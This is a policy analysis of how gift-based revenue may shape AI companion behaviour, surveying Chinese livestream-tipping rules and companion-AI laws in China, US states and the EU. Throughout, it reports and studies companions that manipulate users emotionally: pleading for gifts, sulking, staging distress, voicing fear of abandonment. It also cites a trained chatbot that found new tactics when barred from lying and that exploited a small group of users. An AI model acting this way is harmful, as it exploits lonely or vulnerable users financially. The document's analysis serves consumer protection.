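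Imitation is a serious alternative explanation for what characters say, because language models learn from novels, fan fiction and chat logs full of jealous lovers and tearful partings. Five of the 16 people in Chen and Hiniker's study dated ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek, general assistants that don't sell gifts for a character. The companion that expressed fear that its user would abandon it ran on ChatGPT, as did one that climbed into its user's bed in a role-play after he had put it in another room. The note about "my human partner" came from someone who used Claude and Gemini. If assistants that don't sell gifts produce the same traits, gift income isn't necessary to produce them.

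Virtual gifts and tipping could worsen a tendency that general models already have. Earlier tests found that these models encourage a bond more often than they set limits, so a companion company that starts with one has to decide whether to correct the tendency, leave it alone or strengthen it.

Users also write many of the characters. Another user had based the companion who threatened suicide on a mentally ill man in a novel the woman had not read. That user probably wanted a faithful copy of the character, and may have wanted him to be possessive. But companies still influence which characters people find. Linky, HiWaifu and Paradot display usage figures and ratings for the characters in their marketplaces, and reward creators with in-app currency, including for popularity.

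Finally, some people want these traits. Linky has a category for "yandere" characters, a type from Japanese popular fiction whose love is obsessive and sometimes violent. One Reddit user in the data that Agarwal and colleagues analyzed was shocked when a companion suggested sharing good news with real people, the sort of advice many critics want companions to give more often. Still, demand does not fully justify these traits. A person may enjoy jealousy in a story and hate it at other times, and the woman on Maoxiang objected that her companion constantly turned to sex but could not make it stop.

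These causes can also work together. For example, a novelist invents a jealous man, a fan copies him into an app, lonely readers talk to him for hours, and a ranking promotes him because he is popular. Income plays a role only in the last step, and a ranking that counts hours rather than purchases would promote him even if none of those readers paid.

### A comparison that could isolate the revenue model

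Neither the audit nor the interviews can separate these causes, because the apps also differ in their models, characters, customers and prices. With only five apps, almost any difference in behavior will coincide with some difference in how they charge.

A company could run the cleanest test by randomly assigning new users to versions of an app that start with the same model and characters but earn money through gifts, a subscription or adverts. For six months, the company would have to adjust each version to raise that version's income, as it would in ordinary business, because changing only the prices would leave the characters saying the same things. Independent judges who did not know which version they were reading could then compare how often the characters begged, flattered, sulked or encouraged people to log off. The company would also need to measure users' spending and wellbeing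 to find out who was harmed.

Companies have little reason to publish such a test, so outsiders need a simpler method, such as watching an app when it changes how it charges. Character.AI's introduction of in-app purchases in early 2026 might have been suitable, if researchers had sent its most popular characters the same messages before and after, and had done the same on an app whose prices did not change. But the company was also moving to cheaper models, which might have made its characters needier, so the researchers would still have needed to know the date of each change.

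Researchers could also open pairs of accounts that follow the same script, except that one buys gifts regularly and the other buys nothing. This would test whether a company treats its spenders differently, which the existing audit could not do. A single conversation proves little because replies vary. If a character pleaded with 10% of non-payers and 20% of payers, researchers would need about 200 conversations with each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If they can identify the underlying model, they should also run the script on it without the app's instructions, to measure how much it pleads without them.

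## How regulators have responded to livestream tipping

Chinese regulators have issued orders about livestream gifts since at least 2020. The orders forbid practices that human performers and platforms used to raise gift income. Later orders forbid several of the same practices again, which suggests that the earlier remedies didn't last. Nearly all the rules concern what viewers pay, and very few limit how long they watch.

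### From spending caps to a ban on minors' gifts

In November 2020, China's National Radio and Television Administration, which oversees broadcasting, told livestreaming platforms to accept gifts only from people registered under their real names and to cap the amounts, according to China Daily's *网络直播新规* (2020). Gifts were a fast-growing business at the time. 曾 and 费 cite an estimate that Chinese talent and chat streams took in about 66.7 billion yuan that year, 38% more than in 2019.

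In May 2022 four Chinese government bodies tried to stop people under 18 from sending livestreamers any gifts. China Daily's *Minors barred from buying gifts for livestreamers* (2022) describes an order for platforms to stop offering minors top-ups, virtual gifts and online payments. The order also required platforms to close their services to minors after 10 p.m., a rare limit on time. Officials evidently expected children to use their parents' accounts, because they told platforms to investigate such cases and refund the money.

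In mid-2022 the authorities also ordered platforms to remove tipping leaderboards, according to Caixin's *China Launches Campaign to Clean Up Livestream Tipping* (2025). Rankings survived in some form. Four years later, a journalist for Xinhua, the state news agency, watched a gift battle in which the top-ranked giver spent more than 10,000 yuan in a few minutes (*“豪掷千金”的违规打赏，为何屡禁不止？*, 2026).

### The 2025 campaign against false stories and missing caps

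In October 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, began a two-month campaign against vulgar acts performed for gifts, false identities, pressure on minors, and platform features that encourage very large gifts. Caixin gives a game called "emperor choosing concubines" as an example of the vulgar acts. Some streamers posed as soldiers, doctors or royalty, and others pretended to be poor or invented a personal disaster. China Daily mentions minors being approached under the guise of "dating" or "friendship", and streamers who coached them to get past age checks with a parent's identity documents.

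A performer who invents a disaster is doing what a companion AI would do if it made up a bad day. The studies of streams left it unclear how much sadness earns in tips, but some performers clearly thought it was worth faking. A regulator's list isn't evidence of how common a practice is or how much money it brings in.

Platforms lacked caps on single gifts and daily spending, although the broadcasting regulator had ordered maximum amounts five years earlier. Some also gave big givers privileges, such as immunity from being muted or removed from a stream, even for bad behavior.

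Earlier rules had focused on children, but regulators were now concerned about older adults too. Sixth Tone's *Chinese Government Launches Campaign to Regulate Livestream Tipping* (2025) links the campaign to cases such as that of a 61-year-old man, previously diagnosed with depression, who sent 13 gifts of 3,000 yuan in one day. A 62-year-old gave a streamer 600,000 yuan, some of it from a 100,000-yuan loan.

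### The April 2026 notice

The regulator then put its demands into a standing notice with 11 requirements. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued notice on regulation and management of online live streaming* (2026) dates the notice to April 4, and the regulator published it on April 13.

According to *Livestream tipping services to be regulated* (Jiang, 2026), platforms must now explain their tipping rules directly, without long terms or repeated links, and must offer spending caps and reminders. They must also watch for abnormal tipping and check it with the user. They may not publish a user's spending without consent, or let performers attract gifts by offering cash back or tipping themselves.

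When a platform mutes a performer's account for breaking the rules, it must also suspend the account's right to earn from gifts for two to three times as long as the mute lasts. An account with a record of violations can regain that right only three months after its penalty ends.

According to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China Issues a Notice on Strengthening the Management* (2026), platforms may not rank users by how much they tip, and may not rank, recommend or send traffic to streamers *solely* on the basis of tips. Read literally, "solely" would allow a formula that weighted tips at 90% and viewing time at 10%, and performers would still learn that gifts bring them an audience.

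### Whether children may now give

The notice bars platforms from offering tipping to children under eight. Children aged eight to 15 need a guardian's consent, and minors 16 and older need either that consent or proof of income. This seems to reverse the 2022 ban, under which a 12-year-old could not send a virtual rose even with her mother's permission.

亓玉昆 (2026), in *规管“未成年人打赏”彰显法治担当*, explains that the age groups follow China's Civil Code and add detail to national regulations on protecting minors online. Under the code, a child under eight cannot make a valid purchase alone, an older minor generally needs a guardian's agreement for a large purchase, and a 16-year-old who lives mainly on their own earnings counts as an adult. The online regulations, in force since January 2024, already required platforms to limit how much minors of different ages spend, which suggests that some spending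 by minors was allowed.

The most likely explanation is that the regulator has replaced a flat ban with the consent rule that courts were already applying. But the two documents can also coexist, because the notice sets conditions for serving minors without requiring platforms to serve them. A platform can comply with both by refusing all minors, but if it accepts parental consent, it complies only with the later document.

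Consent is also hard to verify. Jiang describes a 17-year-old who topped up more than 450,000 yuan (about $65,900) in a year through an account linked to his father's bank card. The platform noticed the unusual spending and suspended his top-ups and gifts. He called customer service, pretended to be his father, and got every restriction lifted. A Beijing court ordered the platform to return 240,000 yuan and held the boy and his parents partly responsible for the rest.

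Proof of income mainly tests whether the law treats a teenager as independent. It doesn't ensure that he can afford his gifts, since a 17-year-old with a job can still give away his rent money.

### Staged breakdowns and paid "deep companionship"

In July 2026 the regulator turned to group broadcasts, in which several performers appear together and compete for gifts, often under an agency. Its instructions to officials, published in 中国网信网's *违规PK刺激打赏、内容低俗不良…网信办整治网络娱乐团播乱象* (2026), were to look for performers who staged quarrels or emotional breakdowns so that viewers would pay to comfort them, and for streams that gave the highest tippers priority and tied the size of a tip to emotional "deep companionship". No earlier rule came as close to describing the traits that gift income might produce in a companion AI.

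The campaign also covered the final minutes of a gift battle, when performers repeatedly shout that they are "just a little short". Some battles multiply the points that gifts earn. If points count triple in the last 30 seconds, a 100 yuan gift sent then earns the team as many points as a 300 yuan gift sent earlier. The bonus makes gifts look cheapest when viewers have the least time to think.

Some agencies had staff pose as wealthy fans and send gifts to make heavy spending look normal. This may sometimes backfire, as fake gifts did in the earlier experiment. Agencies also had performers contact givers privately and deceive them about how the performers felt.

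Officials were to punish streams that urged viewers to turn off their spending caps and reminders, which means that viewers can turn them off. This weakens the caps. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a viewer's thoughtful self would set the cap on a quiet afternoon, and their impulsive self would remove it during a battle. Delaying any increase by a day would protect viewers from that impulse and barely inconvenience someone who really wanted to spend more.

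### Narrower measures elsewhere

South Korea has relied on daily limits. In June 2018, under political pressure, the streaming platform AfreecaTV cut the amount a viewer could spend on its gifts, called star balloons, to 1 million won a day, then about $900. A viewer who reached that limit every day could still spend about $27,000 a month, so a daily cap prevents disastrous spending in a single night better than it prevents steady overspending over a year.

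Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, proposed in June 2025 that platforms stop viewers from sending gifts to children who livestream. This would protect children from adults who might pay them to do something sexual, whereas most of the Chinese rules on minors protect children as buyers. China's 2022 order also barred children under 16 from livestreaming and required older minors to have a guardian's consent, according to China Daily.

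American states have mostly responded with lawsuits, such as Utah's over how TikTok ranks streams. In October 2024, the District of Columbia alleged that TikTok was also handling gift money without the licence the District requires of money transmitters. These are allegations, but lawsuits can force companies to produce internal records that a regulator would never see by examining the public side of an app.

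European consumer authorities have focused on in-app currency. In March 2025 they published principles for video games, under which companies should show prices in real money and not force people to buy more currency than they want. YouTube's Jewel bundles create the same problem. The principles were written for games, but the consumer law behind them is broader.

### Four things a rule can act on

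All these measures try to change one of four things, and each leaves a different way round.

| Acts on | Measures | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|
| The payer | Age checks, guardian consent, caps, reminders, refunds | Borrowed accounts, caps switched off, direct transfers |
| The display | Bans on ranking givers, on privileges and on battle multipliers; prices in real money | Spoken praise for top givers, mixed ranking formulas |
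| The performer | Bans on staged misfortune, sexual stunts and paid intimacy | Coded phrases, private contact |
| The platform's income | Suspended gift sales, penalties, the cost of refunds | Passing costs to performers, relying on few people to claim |

The Chinese regulators have used the first three far more than the fourth. They forbid many ways of earning gifts but let the platform keep a share of every gift viewers still send. Xinhua reports that independent streamers usually split gifts equally with the platform, while a streamer with an agency gets about 40%. It says the platforms' share is part of the reason some of them tolerate manipulation.

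In a companion app, spending caps and refunds would work much as they do now on live streams, but bans on tip rankings would do little because the chats are private. A rule against staged distress could work better than it does on live streams, because the company that sells the gifts also controls the character. It would need to change one set of instructions rather than monitor thousands of performers.

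### Refunds and the platform's share

A refund protects the payer, but it could also discourage the platform from taking the money in the first place. The case of the 17-year-old suggests this deterrent is weak. If the platform kept the usual half of his 450,000 yuan, it took 225,000 yuan and the court made it return 240,000, a loss of about 15,000 yuan before legal costs.

Now suppose the platform faced many such cases and only some families claimed. Its average gain per case would be:

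225,000 − (share of families who win a refund × 240,000)

The gain disappears only when about 94% of families win. If half win, the platform keeps an average of 105,000 yuan per case. These figures assume that the platform pays the whole refund itself and faces no penalty, but they show why refunds to the few people who sue are unlikely to change a platform's behaviour. According to Xinhua, many people give up because evidence is hard to preserve, the payments stretch over a long period, and it is unclear how the streamer, agency and platform should split the cost of a refund.

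Courts have also ordered refunds for adults. A married man gave a streamer up to 3.4 million yuan in a single month during what he believed was an offline romance with her. The court found that she had deliberately induced the gifts and that the platform had failed to supervise her, and it ordered the platform to return 7.875 million yuan. In another case, a retired man moved from sending gifts to transferring money directly through a messaging app, which a cap inside the streaming app would not have limited. His family recovered 144,000 yuan plus interest from the streamer.

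### What happened after the rules

The 2022 ban on tipping by minors does not seem to have cost the industry much. Caixin's *China's Livestream Platforms Ordered to Stop Minors Tipping* (2022) warned that it could threaten a promising source of revenue. Yet Kuaishou's annual results show that its live-streaming income rose from about 31 billion yuan in 2021 to about 35 billion yuan in 2022. Sixth Tone reports that China's whole online performance industry, including short videos, brought in 213 billion yuan in 2024, up 1.5% from 2023. Minors using their own accounts may never have supplied much of the money, or their spending may have moved to their parents' accounts.

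China's ban on livestream tipping by minors did not stop all underage giving. Sixth Tone reports that the Beijing Internet Court handled nearly 700 cases about minors' spending on games and livestream gifts in the three years to October 2025. The average case involved more than 80,000 yuan, and the largest 3.1 million. The ban may still have reduced underage giving, and the case count can't rule that out. It includes disputes over games, some of the spending may predate the ban, and a rule that promises refunds encourages more families to come forward.

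Changes to a platform's features have had a more visible effect on income. Tencent Music Entertainment, which runs music and karaoke apps with live streams, reported that revenue from its social entertainment services fell by 49% year on year in the third quarter of 2023, a far larger drop than any that followed the ban on minors. The company attributed the fall mainly to its own risk controls, including changes to some interactive functions in its streams. However, the figure covers only one company, and some of its biggest givers may have moved their spending to a rival.

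By late August, officials had acted against more than 7,200 group broadcasts and 2,200 accounts in the July 2026 campaign, according to the regulator's own report, published in Guangming Online's *中央网信办深入推进网络娱乐团播乱象整治工作* (2026). Bilibili had removed point multipliers and features that encouraged viewers to push a performer up the rankings. WeChat's video service had begun checking the identity of performers who looked underage, and Xiaohongshu was showing streams with constant shouting to fewer people. The regulator said these steps had effectively curbed efforts to induce tips, but it gave no figures for viewers' spending before and after.

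Company accounts don't yet show what effect the April notice has had. DouYu's live-streaming revenue fell year on year in the second quarter of 2026, which began around the time of the notice, but the company gave other reasons for the decline.

The fake-gift experiment gives some reason to doubt that hiding rankings will always reduce spending. If rivals' gifts discourage heavy givers, hiding the top giver's total might lead the next few to give more. 曾 and 费 found that audiences differ in how they react to top givers, so the same ban on rankings could raise income on one stream and lower it on another. It would still remove the public contest, which may be worth doing for other reasons.

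### Adult choice and performers' livelihoods

The case for protecting adults is that they, like children, can lose control of their tipping. 孟嘉多 (2026), in *别让直播打赏的“狂欢”，变成现实生活的“劫难”*, argues that when adults do, the causes are often more serious, such as loneliness or pressure at work, and so are the consequences, from maxed-out credit to embezzlement. He wants platforms to block abnormal gifts before they go through.

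"Abnormal" describes the amount of a tip, which doesn't show whether the giver can afford it. The court that ordered the 7.875 million yuan refund avoided this problem by looking at how the streamer had obtained the money. Judging the streamer's conduct doesn't interfere with wealthy givers who are content, but any remedy comes years late, and only for people who kept the evidence.

Performers also have a stake in these rules. When the first caps appeared in 2020, Liu Yuanju, a researcher at the Shanghai Institute of Finance and Law, said in *Stronger management urged over livestreaming platforms* (Zhao, 2020) that regulators should also encourage people who make a living from streaming to produce better work. Sixth Tone reports that about 33 million streamer accounts are active each month, though many must belong to hobbyists. The July 2026 campaign also targeted agencies that forced performers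 to stream for excessive hours or through the night.

A cap on gifts can cost performers a lot of money while affecting few viewers. In the invented app with 1,000 users, a cap of $100 a month would restrict only the ten whales who gave $500 each, but it would cut gift income from $5,900 to $1,900. A human streamer with that audience would lose about two thirds of her gift income, and nobody would be better off if the whales could easily afford their gifts.

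The same cap would change which character traits are profitable. Without it, the needy manner raised gift income by 9%. With it, the whales already give as much as the cap allows, so neediness brings in nothing more from them and still drives away 45 people who gave $10 each. Income falls by 24%, from $1,900 to $1,450, and the company would earn more by dropping the trait. No official has to define neediness or read anyone's chats. But the cap must be lower than what the whales would otherwise give, and it must apply to each person's total giving across accounts. YouTube's limit of $2,000 a day is too high to restrict any whale in the example, so the needy manner would be as profitable as before.

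## Rules for companion AI that bear on spending and attachment

China and twelve American states now have rules specifically for companion AI. Most of them concern suicide, sexual content, children and long hours of use. They rarely mention spending, so an app could comply with several of these laws even if its character asked the user for a virtual gift every night.

### China's measures on human-like AI

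The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other departments issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026) on April 10, and they took effect on July 15. They cover AI services that imitate a person's character and way of thinking and speaking to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. Customer service bots, work assistants and study tools are exempt if they don't involve such interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the measures are unlikely to apply to providers based abroad.

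Two of the prohibitions could apply to gifts. A provider may not cater to users so excessively that it induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. It also may not use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their lawful interests. Neither clause mentions payment, but *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) interprets the second as covering improper steering of spending. On that reading, a character that talked a man into giving away his rent money would break the rule, but one that talked a hundred thousand people into each buying a 30-yuan rose might not, because any single purchase would be hard to call unreasonable or harmful.

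A provider that discovers a user is facing or has suffered a major financial loss must step in and call the user's guardian or emergency contact. This rule, presumably written with fraud in mind, also covers a user who tells his companion that he has spent his savings on it. The company that received the money would then have to step in.

Minors get firmer protection. Providers may not offer them virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use any other human-like service. Guardians must also be able to limit a child's spending, which is the text's only mention of spending. The text sets no spending cap for adults, although Chinese regulators have required caps on livestream gifts since 2020.

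The measures are more specific about time. Providers must remind users how long they have been talking after every two hours of continuous use, and may not prolong a conversation to stop someone from leaving. They must also send provincial regulators a safety assessment before launching a service, and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover the number of users, their ages and how long they stay, but not what they spend, so regulators might not learn from it that a few dozen people supplied most of the income.

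If no other law sets a penalty, the fine for a serious violation is at most 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health was harmed. A platform that kept half of the 17-year-old's 450,000 yuan in livestream gifts would have made 225,000 yuan, more than either fine. But regulators can order a service to shut down, which is a much greater threat.

On the day the measures took effect, ByteDance and Alibaba ended the companion features of their general assistants, Doubao and Qianwen, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*. ByteDance gave Doubao's users three months to move their data to Maoxiang, its companion app, which sells in-app currency. Rules meant to reduce dependence may therefore have moved some attached users to an app where there is more to buy.

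### The rewards clause that California dropped

New York's companion law has been in force since November 2025. *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires operators to have a protocol for responding to suicidal users. *Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires them to tell users at the start of a conversation, and every three hours after that, that they are not communicating with a human. Neither section restricts requests for money.

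California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) also requires a suicide protocol and a notice if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. It adds break reminders and limits on sexual content for users the operator knows are minors. It doesn't mention gifts or purchases either, but earlier drafts would have restricted how chatbots reward users. As introduced, the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving minors rewards at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions, or from encouraging more use. Legislators then extended this clause to users of all ages.

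The draft would probably have covered a companion that says "I love you" after a user's third, ninth and eleventh gifts, because the user can't know which gift will earn the reward. It might also have covered card draws, if the character handed out the cards. But it would not have covered a character that asked for a $5 rose and thanked every giver in the same way, because the clause was aimed at engagement, and a plain request for money encourages payment.

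The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) records arguments for and against the bill's clause on variable rewards. California's pediatricians supported the clause because such rewards can lead to compulsive use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, replied that a blanket restriction on this kind of speech would have to pass the strictest constitutional test. It doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify keeping all adults from using chatbots this way. CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025), which tracks changes between versions, shows that the clause was removed before the bill passed.

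Oregon has since enacted a similar rule for minors. The state's *Enrolled Senate Bill 1546* requires reasonable measures to stop a companion from delivering rewards or affirmations, "either on a variable schedule or otherwise", that are meant to reinforce behavior or maximize time spent. Giving a gift is a behavior, and warm thanks could count as an affirmation, so the clause might apply to how a character responds to a gift, even one it didn't ask for.

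### Washington's ban on soliciting gifts from minors

Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires operators, from January 1, 2027, to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques", including soliciting gifts, in-app purchases or other spending "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* reports that the signed law lists this technique and allows individuals to sue.

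The ban applies only if the operator knows the user is under 18 or if the companion is directed at minors. A 16-year-old who gave a false birth date is protected only once the operator finds out, and adults are not protected.

The wording also leaves gaps. It clearly covers "I can't stay with you unless you buy the ring" but probably not "I'd love that ring", which doesn't make the relationship depend on the purchase. Another item on the list bars simulated loneliness, guilt and distress, but only when the user has shown a wish to end the conversation, use the app less or delete the account. At other times, a character could act sad that nobody bought it a birthday present.

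Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) objected to the bill's vague definitions and asked for testable requirements based on concrete product features. That is a fair criticism of the item on "excessive praise", since companies and courts could disagree about how much praise is excessive. The gift item is easier to test because a company can search its characters' replies for mentions of purchases.

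Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count three state laws in effect and nine that start in 2027. The laws differ a good deal. According to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), complying with California's law is not enough to satisfy Washington's and Oregon's, which also ban manipulative techniques. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* reports that California's governor vetoed a bill in 2025 that would have protected minors from manipulative features.

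### Rules that could protect adults

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Snap and the owner of Character.AI, to answer questions about their companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from user engagement and how they develop and approve characters. Honest answers to both questions could show whether income influenced how the characters were designed, which outsiders have been unable to establish. The orders began a study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. The agency's earlier study of social media companies took almost four years to produce a report.

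The FTC can also act against unfair or deceptive practices toward customers of any age. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. The agency has long held that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. That would help with small gifts bought by many people, such as the hundred thousand roses, which China's clause on unreasonable decisions might miss.

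The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Under the Act's preamble, harm includes damage to financial interests, and the company need not have intended the harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. However, the word "purposefully" makes it arguable whether the ban covers a manipulative habit that a model picked up in training, and a few small gifts are unlikely to count as significant harm.

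A second ban covers AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. A companion that pressed a heavily indebted user to spend money might fall under it. Loneliness is not listed, though a lawyer could try to argue that it is part of someone's social situation.

A closer parallel is an older European consumer law that forbids traders to tell customers that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if they don't buy. Legislators evidently thought it was unfair to use this kind of pity to sell. A companion that says it will be lonely appeals to the same pity, although a virtual character has no livelihood to lose.

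The Digital Fairness Act could regulate companions more directly. The European Commission has consulted on manipulative and addictive design, in-app currency and random draws, and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments must then agree on a text, so the law is unlikely to bind companies for some years. 段 and colleagues note that some members of the Parliament also want the AI Act to classify companions as high-risk. Italy's data protection authority has fined Replika's owner €5 million, but over personal data and age checks rather than sales.

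### A companion that felt unloved until the last gift

Suppose a 45-year-old man has talked to the same AI companion for eight months and sends it about $40 of gifts a month. One evening the companion tells him it felt unloved until his last gift. It doesn't ask for anything, but he sends another gift, for $15.

| Rule | Does it protect him? | Would it reach the remark? |
|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures | Yes, if he lives in China | Perhaps, if his spending was unreasonable and harmed him |
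| New York and California | Only through notices and suicide protocols | No |
| Washington's gift clause | No, he is an adult | Arguably, if he were a minor |
| Oregon's rewards clause | No, he is an adult | Arguably, if he were a minor and the purpose was to reinforce giving |
| FTC powers | Yes | Perhaps, as deception or as a small harm to many people |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if he lives in the EU | Probably not, unless the gifts did serious financial damage |

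The remark implies that the character will feel unloved again, as it did before the gift, if he stops giving, and that he can prevent this for $15. The company could still call the remark a thank-you, since it refers to a gift he has already given. A ban on asking for gifts would therefore miss it, and a company could get around the ban by having all its characters talk this way.

A better rule would forbid a character from making its affection, mood or survival depend on payment. The character could say "Thank you, I love it" but not "I felt unloved until you sent it." Inspectors could check this by having one test account stop giving while another continues, then comparing how warm the character is to each. But some people buy gifts because they enjoy pleasing the character, and if its mood could not improve at all, they would be paying only for an animation. The rule could allow a brief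 show of pleasure while forbidding the character from sulking, withdrawing or claiming to have suffered when no gift comes.

Whether the man was deceived is harder to settle. He knows the companion is software, and the company can argue that no reasonable adult would take the companion's feelings literally, any more than he would believe an actor. But he acted as if those feelings mattered, and the remark earned money only because he did. New York's notice doesn't solve this, since Neuro-sama's fans know that Neuro-sama is an AI and still say they pay out of affection.

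### Applying livestream rules to a private chat

Of the livestream rules, payment caps would carry over to companion apps far better than bans on ranking gift-givers. None of the companion laws discussed here caps what adults can spend. A cap would have to cover everything a user spends on companions, because a company could easily avoid a cap on gifts alone by selling the same affection as a $300 "devotion" subscription.

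A ban on solicitation would be harder to apply to companion AI than to livestreams. A human performer who begs knows she is doing it, and her agency may have told her to. A companion trained on gifts could learn to beg without being told to, so a rule that punished only deliberate begging would excuse a company that never checked for it. Washington's duty to take "reasonable measures" is better suited to this problem because it makes the company responsible for prevention. Oregon's clause depends on the purpose of the reward, which would be hard to prove if the behavior came from training.

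No company could prevent every plea for gifts. If an app handles a million conversations a day, 2% of them contain a plea, and a filter catches 95% of the pleas, 1,000 still get through each day. A company that kept rewarding the model for gifts would also train it to make pleas that the filter misses. The chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues similarly found a new tactic when it could no longer lie. It also gave its worst advice only to a few users, so a company should test its characters with simulated users who have long histories of giving.

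Restrictions on what a character may say are also the most open to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's free-speech objection. 段 and colleagues describe a Florida case that may weaken this objection. A federal court declined, at an early stage, to treat a chatbot's output as automatically protected speech, and it allowed claims about Character.AI's design to proceed under product liability law. A cap or a refund rule would avoid most of this dispute because it regulates a sale.

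### Making pleas less profitable

Regulators could reduce what a character's plea for gifts earns without restricting what the character says. Suppose the company could keep a gift only if the giver confirmed it a week later. If people confirmed 95% of ordinary gifts but only 70% of those that followed a plea, the company would keep $95 of every $100 in ordinary gifts. A plea that raised giving by 20% would bring in $120, of which the company would keep $84. The plea would have to raise giving by about 36% to match the $95 from ordinary gifts.

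Those rates are invented, and very attached users might confirm everything. The app would also have to withhold cancellations from the character, which could otherwise make users feel guilty for taking their money back. Still, the rule would give companies a reason to prefer gifts that people are glad to have given.

Fixed damages could have a similar effect. California's law lets an injured person recover at least $1,000 per violation. The law doesn't cover gifts, but if it did, the company would lose money on $5 gifts obtained by pleading if more than one giver in 200 won a claim. Simple refunds deter much less, as the case of the 17-year-old showed.

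### Keeping payment data out of training

A regulator could also bar companies from training companions on what users pay, so the reward model would never learn which replies tend to come before a gift. Two provisions in China's measures point in this direction. Providers may not make psychological control or inducing dependence a goal of their service, and they may not train models on sensitive personal information from users' conversations without separate consent. 段 and colleagues think the second rule may require changes to the common practice of using people's data unless they opt out. But neither provision bans training on gifts. A company could say its goal was income rather than dependence, and could ask its users for consent.

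Removing payment data from training would greatly reduce the influence of the biggest spenders. In the invented app, the ten whales supplied 85% of the gift income. Suppose each of them sends 100 messages a day and each of the other 990 users sends five. If the company trains on replies to messages instead of gifts, the whales supply about 17% of the training data. If it gives each user equal weight, their share falls to 1%. Equal weighting would still not guarantee safety, since the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained learned to exploit a group whose share was not much larger.

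The separation would have to cover more than training, since A/B tests and written instructions can favor gifts too. The people who choose between versions, write the instructions and decide which characters to promote would also have to work without sales figures. Holmstrom and Milgrom's idea of giving different tasks to different people supports this separation, though a small start-up may have only one team.

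Payment data can leak back into training through the conversations. The character has to know about a gift to react to it, so the chat log will contain lines such as "Thank you for the ring". A model trained to predict whether people return could learn from those lines that people who give gifts come back more often, and so favor replies that lead to gifts. The company could try to remove every exchange about gifts from the training data, but it would miss some, and the character might become worse at thanking people.

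A ban on training with payment data could also make companions more absorbing, because companies would probably train on replies, session length or return visits instead. Training on session length rewards the model for prolonging even unpaid conversations, which a company that trains on gifts has some reason to cut short. The ban would therefore work better alongside limits on training for time spent. Companies could replace both signals with users' later judgment of a conversation.

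Some staff would still need to see what people spend. Without payment records, a company can't enforce a cap, refund a child's gifts or notice that someone's spending has jumped from $40 a month to $4,000. A workable rule would let a safety team use the records to slow a user's spending or offer help, but would keep the records from the people and systems that shape the character.

Outsiders can't verify any of this by talking to a companion, so an auditor would need access to the company's training data and test results. China's safety assessments already cover how providers handle training data, so its regulators could ask during those assessments whether a purchase was ever used as a training label.
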